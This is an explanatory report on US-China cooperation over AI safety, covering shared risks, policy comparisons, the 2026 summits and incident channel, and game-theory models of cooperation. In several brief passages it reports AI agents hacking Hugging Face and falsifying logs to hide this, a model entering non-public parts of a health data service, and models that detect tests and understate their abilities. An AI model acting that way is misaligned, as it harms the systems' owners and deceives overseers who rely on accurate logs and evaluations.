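# Sustaining cooperation on AI safety between powers whose interests only partly coincide

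## What do rival powers want in common from AI safety, and what divides them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. The United States and China build the most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind, and their governments compete for the lead because they expect it to bring economic and military strength. Both countries also face some of the same dangers. A model released in one country can help a criminal in another, and a fault in a military AI system can start a crisis that neither government wanted.

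Their interests therefore coincide only in part. Each side gains if both cooperate, but each also wants an advantage over the other, which theorists call a mixed-motive situation. Allies can face this too, since American and European companies compete for the same customers, but allies trust each other more and agree more about how a country should be run.

Cooperation under these conditions needs support, and people have proposed joint projects, treaties and shared values to provide it. In a joint project, governments carry out work together, as the American and Russian space agencies do on the International Space Station. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Shared values are common beliefs about what is right or legitimate. The members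 of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, start from similar ideas about elected government and free speech, and they work on common AI guidance through the Hiroshima Process.

Rival powers can have a common interest without sharing values. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The two governments held opposed ideas of a good society, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war that nobody had ordered.

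### What safety standards cover

AI safety standards are agreed ways of testing models, setting risk thresholds, reporting incidents and keeping models secure, and may be voluntary or binding. Testers assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards survive a deliberate attack. A risk threshold sets in advance when a model is too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way and what its developer must then do. Some thresholds use the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of danger. For instance, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

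Incident reporting needs a common definition of an incident, and rules on how serious one must be to require a report and who should receive it. Security mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on how to protect weights, and even on how an outsider might check that protection, without showing each other the weights.

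### The dangers they share

The two governments' interests overlap most on misuse by third parties. Neither gains if a criminal group gets help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, a Chinese argument for cooperation from Tsinghua University, warns that small groups or even individuals could acquire abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. No government can prevent this alone, because many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. An American rule for American companies doesn't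 affect a model that a Chinese company has already published, and the reverse is also true.

AI accidents cross borders because the software does. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that act without step-by-step instructions, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a foreign company's system harms a country's hospitals or banks, that country's government has no inspectors inside the company and may learn the cause only if someone abroad chooses to tell it. It is harder to say how fast such accidents are increasing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by a Chinese scholar and a British-based scholar, says documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in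 2024. But existing incident databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so some of that rise may reflect greater press attention.

Loss of human control would mean that operators could no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes early warnings of this in models that can detect when they are being tested and may then understate their abilities. It also raises the concern that developers now use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision hard for people to check. A government that imposed strict rules on its own laboratories would slow them somewhat and could still be exposed to a system that escaped from a rival's laboratory.

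Xiao argues that as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A government can make its own systems more reliable, but it cannot control how officers on the other side interpret a fault in them. To avoid military escalation, it also needs a way to explain quickly what has happened. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that a warning system for AI incidents would not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to admit that they share vulnerabilities.

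### Whether they see the same dangers

Two governments exposed to the same danger may describe it differently or care about it to different degrees. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in what each country's institutions write for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers but excluding international declarations. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings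 or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and officials |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque workings; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; simulated attacks; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
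| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two countries agreed most about matters close to ordinary product quality and least about risk assessment and disclosure, both of which a serious safety agreement would probably need. The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities also covers considerable variation. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement about chemical and biological weapons, although a Chinese standard that mentioned them in one draft omitted them from a later one. They found only some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, which American documents discussed much more.

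These grades are informed judgements. Two of the researchers graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently it had sorted the passages. The American half of the comparison relies heavily on Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Chinese official language has also changed. In October 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson gave keeping AI under human control as a reason for new export rules, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The comparison is good evidence that common ground existed in 2024, but weaker evidence of where it lies now.

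The word "safety" can also hide a disagreement about speech and state power. When a Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, it filed the problem under "content security", together with gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much a model adds to a would-be weapon-maker's abilities. Chinese testers paid more attention to politically sensitive material, and companies whose algorithms could mobilise the public had to file them with the internet regulator. Much of what a Chinese official would count as safety testing would be censorship to an American. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that technical bodies discuss the safety of commercial products while governments discuss national security. That seems sensible, since neither discussion requires agreement on what citizens may read.

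State involvement in the AI industry also causes friction. Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* reports that the Chinese government has paid for laboratories, data centres and start-ups, and has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the semiconductor industry. American officials are therefore quick to attribute a Chinese company's conduct to the state. The American government intervenes as well. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the government asked Anthropic, a leading US developer, to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction.

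### The contest over the lead

Most of the disagreements stem from who is ahead in AI development. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Lim and Kok report that the Chinese government says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. This objection is understandable because a limit that kept both countries at their current levels would favor the one that is ahead.

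The United States has tried hardest to keep its lead in computing power. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2020, and Chinese companies have responded in part by using chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). About 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide that much (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also covers chips already installed if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia,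 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with some exceptions, as do those bound for the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Trump left for China on the day the chip rule came out, and it took effect on the day set for his meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings, so the timing may have been partly a bargaining move. That same week the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in AI's military decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement. He also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, and his department wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, as Mint reported.

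China has begun to build its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports. Exporters would need a licence to export the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (a measure of size) or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The proposal is still a draft, but companies must already register such exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the training threshold is the same as the one in Biden's order. By late October no released Chinese model had reached that threshold, but four had exceeded the one for size.

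The ministry's stated purpose is to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk reads many of the controls as protection for intellectual property, and notes that in recent years the list has given China leverage over countries that depend on its technology. Both motives are probably at work. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and eases the export of open-source models, which malicious users can most easily obtain and alter. This leaves a large gap in protection against misuse, so the draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable secrets at home.

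The most bitter dispute of 2026 is over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a case, found by Reuters, in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*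 (2026).

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design. Either way, distillation makes safety cooperation harder, because a foreign tester has to question a model, and the answers can also be used to distill it.

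### The case against talking

Sceptics fear that safety talks would help the rival or slow the leader. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, set out the first fear in detail. Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, training on human feedback, a standard way to make a model behave as intended, also makes it more useful. A rival that is behind may gain more from shared work than the leader does. Testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks can expose national secrets. A partner acting in bad faith could plant a hidden weakness in whatever the two sides build together.

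The researchers reply that the danger of helping a rival depends on the topic. It is greater for joint testing and shared computing infrastructure. It is smaller for common protocols, which mostly record what all parties already know, and for research on verification, or how to check that another party is keeping an agreement. Under the Open Skies treaty, for example, members flew only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew beforehand how much the others would see. This reply addresses the concern fairly well, though it rests on the researchers' own assessment of each topic rather than on a trial. They concede that countries also use standard-setting to favour their own companies.

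The fear of slowing the leader is harder to address. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds most directly, arguing that an American race against China would itself risk letting a superintelligent system escape human control, so winning might not be worth much. Anyone who thinks that risk is remote, or that China would race regardless, has little reason to accept this argument. Incident alerts and shared definitions are much smaller concessions for the leader because neither requires it to stop building.

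## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They had also agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the American side, take part in every major military operation that uses AI. These agreements are soft law, meaning declarations and understandings that states have no legal duty to keep, and most are only a sentence or two long.

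### The Biden years

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Each government mentioned the talks in its published summary of the meeting. The presidents also restored military contacts that China had cut in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. They issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts suggest that they came for different reasons. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. They found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where each country co-sponsored the other's non-binding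 General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

The most specific promise of the period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a report on the later Shenzhen meeting, recalls this precedent. Both governments published the promise, but neither explained what human control requires or how each side could verify the other's compliance. The promise also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. Still, both had put the same limit on a military use of AI in writing.

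### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration held no AI talks with China in its first 20 months. AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose hacking ability had worried senior officials in both countries. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI and that both feared its misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

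The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit instead emphasized deals, with a headline about historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' summaries and found that Washington had promoted deals while Beijing had promoted a doctrine. Both governments used the term "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

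In July the two governments had still announced few details of the dialogue, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Later that month, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials had not settled the dates.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to the White House, with trade and AI on the agenda. Bessent told reporters that the two sides would meet again but gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent told the American channel CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks,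 including runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic and trade consultations, in a report carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House published its list of outcomes late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry followed with a one-page statement the next day. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the American text, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two statements.

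| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Wording | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The statement says "AI" |

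The two accounts match on substance, unlike those of the Geneva talks, but differ on terminology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had adopted it. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China took the American position seriously and respected the wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The difference could matter if anyone disputes the channel's scope, because "superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than people, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not fit that description.

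The governments also disagreed about the scope of the dialogue, and China accepted a narrow arrangement without giving up its aim of a wider one. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement, limited to safety and alerts between two countries, looked more like the American idea. China, the journalist said, had long wanted a broad, multilateral approach with ethical guidelines and human control, and had recently founded an international AI organisation. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

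The Chinese statement also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but better crisis communication could help officers tell a fault from an attack. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the memorandum was still unfinished later that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

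### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship.

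The understanding on military AI became public a day later, when Bessent described it in a CNBC interview. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Xi's published words are compatible with such an understanding, but only the American side has described one.

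Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first phrase would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander must confirm each strike or need only approve the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

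The answers matter because both militaries have reasons to hurry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless clear limits define which decisions belong to people. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would still satisfy Bessent's wording. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima promise did, but the Lima promise was better documented because both governments published the same commitment.

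Trump's own remarks that month are hard to reconcile. In a speech to the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said that it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's appeal for cooperation. Yet after meeting Xi, Trump told Fox News that both of them wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He later said at the White House that the two had agreed to introduce certain safety measures jointly, as the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек* reported, but he did not name them. He may reject international regulators but accept rules that he and Xi settle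 between themselves. This reading fits all three remarks, but no published text confirms it.

### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had confirmed it for the 27th, but named no official as its source. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By 5 December, no account of a meeting on the 27th had emerged, and neither government had announced a result. The delegations may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

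Officials may also be counting the Shenzhen summit as a round of talks. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI there in about two months, and both Bessent and He Lifeng sat in on the presidents' meeting. But UDN's date and Caixin's description both point to a separate round after the summit.

The number of earlier rounds is uncertain. UDN treats the New York talks as the first. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would hold its first meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry did not correct the question or give a date. The ministry told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

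### What the incident channel still lacks

If an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, the company first has to notice. It might not, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to an earlier VOA report. The company must then tell its own government, and a legal duty to report will probably be needed to ensure that it does. American officials have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to pass on, and somebody in Beijing has to receive the message and judge whether to believe it. Finally, both governments need to know what to do next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer on what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

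Experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health data service that were not open to the public, and the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A similar case between the United States and China would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could flood the channel with reports of minor faults, but a high one might delay the first message until the damage was done, when the other side would already be guessing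 at the cause.

The channel's scope is also undecided. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving its own models. It is unclear which government would have to give warning if a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A rule written for accidents, where reporting means admitting a fault, may not suit attacks, where it may mean revealing how a government's intelligence services found out.

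Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution. Sisson says that an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The channel would therefore also need a fast route from the technical staff to each president's office.

The hardest part to settle may be what happens after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, who cited Cold War crisis lines as a precedent when he wrote about the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubts that either government could yet assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An attacker could also blame a runaway agent, so the recipient would want evidence, such as the agent's logs or the company's record of the test. These could expose how the model works, and Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.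 The governments would also have to settle who must act. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that laboratories must answer for their own conduct. But if an American company's agent took a Chinese hospital offline, Chinese officials would probably still expect Washington to make the company stop.

### Trade negotiators in charge

In Geneva in 2024, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and diplomats led the Chinese one. In 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, who also negotiate over tariffs, lead the talks, and UDN reports that officials prepared the November round within the trade consultations. This arrangement is practical because trade negotiators meet often and both men can speak for their presidents. It probably also explains why the two sides reached the September agreement within a week.

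It also makes cooperation on AI safety depend on the trade relationship. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, to January 2027. If the truce collapses, either government could cancel the AI talks as an easy way to protest, much as China cut military contacts in 2022. Finance officials also don't know how to test a model or read an incident report, and neither government has said which technical bodies will take part.

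The published descriptions of the dialogue cover risks and benefits, testing, human control and incident alerts. Neither government has listed chip controls as a subject. Bessent separated the two issues in an interview, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States was tightening its limits on chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead and Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport.

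Keeping chips out of the dialogue lets the two sides discuss safety without first settling their worst dispute, but it also limits what they can achieve. China wants access to computing power more than anything else from the United States in this field, so a dialogue that excludes it has little to offer China in return for restraint that would disadvantage it. Bessent and He could not fully control the issue in any case. The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* reported that members of Congress were trying in December to write tighter chip controls and location tracking for exported chips into the annual defence bill.

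### A ceiling or a base

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he argues that the United States leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks the talks could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret.

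Others see the same modest results as a beginning. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the governments to start by telling each other how they see the risks and what they can do about them at home. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

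These views are closer than they look, because hardly anyone expects a large bargain soon. Even Chan, who thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes talks easier to approve, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The disagreement is about whether small steps lead to bigger ones, and the reasons Americans give for talking may affect whether they do. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, argued in July that dialogue helps the United States learn where Chinese AI is going and what its vulnerabilities are, and even exploit them. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

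So far the record fits McGuire's estimate better. The Shenzhen meeting produced a promise that only one side has described, and ten weeks after the September summit the incident channel still had no published definition of an incident. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. A written definition and a named office at each end of the channel would be small achievements, but also the first sign that the two governments can turn their statements into a working arrangement.

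## Why does cooperation fail when both sides would gain from it?

Two governments can fail to reach or keep an agreement on AI even when both would gain from it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, identifies several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose each government can either restrain its AI programme, for instance by testing every model fully before release, or race ahead. There are then four possible outcomes, and what the governments do depends on how each ranks them.

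### Two games that look alike

The table shows what government A gets in two well-known games. Government B faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. The numbers have no unit and only express how much a government values each outcome.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| A races while B restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| A restrains while B races | 0 | 0 |

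In the prisoner's dilemma, government A does better by racing, whatever government B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Trust would not help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 2 points by racing. The two sides need enforcement, meaning a penalty for cheating that is larger than the gain from it.

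The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, if one government shows restraint, the other does best by showing restraint too, which yields 4 rather than 3. If one races, the other still does best by racing, which yields 2 rather than 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, since neither government would want to change course alone. Joint restraint can last without punishment, but each government needs assurance that the other will show restraint too.

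The payoffs determine how confident a government must be that the other side will show restraint before it does the same. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though joint restraint is the outcome it wants most. At 70%, the figures are 2.8 and 2.7, so it shows restraint.

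The same calculation gives a general rule. Let L be what a government loses by restraining itself while its rival races, instead of racing too, and let G be what it gains by joining a rival's restraint instead of exploiting it. Restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival will restrain itself is above L/(L + G). In the stag hunt above, L is 2 and G is 1, so the threshold is 2/3.

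*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how such doubts arise even between states that want only to be safe, because what one state does for its own security tends to make others less secure. Jervis expects cooperation more often when being exploited does little harm and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to draw with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

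An outsider cannot tell from the conduct of two racing governments whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and the remedy for one can do harm in the other. Reassuring a rival in a prisoner's dilemma invites exploitation, while threatening a nervous rival in a stag hunt lower its confidence and may push it below the level it needs to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complains that the theory offers no guidance on how to rank the outcomes, so most of the work is arguing about the rankings. The same is true of AI, and the disputes below over relative gains and superintelligence are largely about which ranking is right.

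### Repeated dealings and slow detection

Because governments deal with each other repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon gives the example of two rivals who can each leave the other's spy satellites alone for fear of losing their own. How well the threat of retaliation works depends on how soon the victim notices cheating and how much both sides care about the future.

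Let T be the payoff from defecting against a partner who cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both defect. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a point in the next round is worth today. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. Suppose one side defects for n rounds before the other notices, after which both defect permanently.

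A government that keeps the agreement collects R in every round, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat collects T for n rounds and P from then on, worth [T(1 − d^n) + P × d^n]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^n) + P × d^n, which rearranges to:

d^n ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose each side gets R = 3 per round when both cooperate and P = 1 when both cheat, and values each round at d = 0.9 times the round before. A side that cheats while the other cooperates gets T per round until the other responds. The agreement survives a delay of k rounds before that response if d^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P). If T is 5, this threshold is 0.5, so the agreement survives a delay of six rounds (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). If T is 12, the threshold rises to about 0.82, and the agreement survives a delay of only one round. If T is more than 21, even one round is too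 long. Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time.

The tolerable delay also shrinks when the relationship is less likely to last. With T back at 5 and d at 0.8, it falls from six rounds to three. The AI talks between the United States and China depend on a short trade truce, and a later president could drop them. Neither government therefore has much reason to count on rewards several years away.

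Cooperation is harder to sustain when the prize for cheating is decisive than when it is only large. The formula assumes that the cheated side can still retaliate and bring the cheat's payoff down to P. If a secret advance produces a lead that nobody can reverse, the cheat keeps receiving T forever. Since T is larger than R, cheating is then the better choice at any discount factor. The other side therefore has to detect the cheating while it can still respond, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that this response window shrinks during a pause as computing power grows. A promise to report accidents could survive slow detection, because breaking it gains little, while a promise not to train a superintelligent system might fail under the same monitoring.

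The prize also matters when everyone would suffer from an accident. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories and compares the risk of catastrophe when they race with the risk under a common rule. Where full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap between the two risks, even if the laboratories still ignore the danger they impose on others. Where the chance is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, but its share falls to 44% when averaged over removing it before and after the laboratories' disregard for others.

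Assuming that retaliation lasts forever simplifies the algebra, but permanent retaliation would be reckless in practice. A government that never forgave a suspected breach would eventually mistake a malfunction for one and end an agreement that nobody had broken. A shorter punishment allows for mistakes but deters less. With T at 5 and detection after one round, cheating gains 2 points. One round of joint racing afterwards takes away only 1.8 points, discounted to the present, so cheating is still worthwhile. Two rounds take away 3.42, which is enough to deter it. With T at 12, the punishment has to last seven rounds. A larger gain from cheating therefore requires a longer punishment, which both sides must also endure after a false alarm.

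### Shared stakes, a long future and few players

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explained much of the cooperation and conflict between states by three conditions: how far their interests coincide, how much they care about future dealings (the "shadow of the future"), and how many states are involved. "Anarchy" here means only that no government stands above the states. In game theory, the payoffs represent the first condition and the discount factor represents the second.

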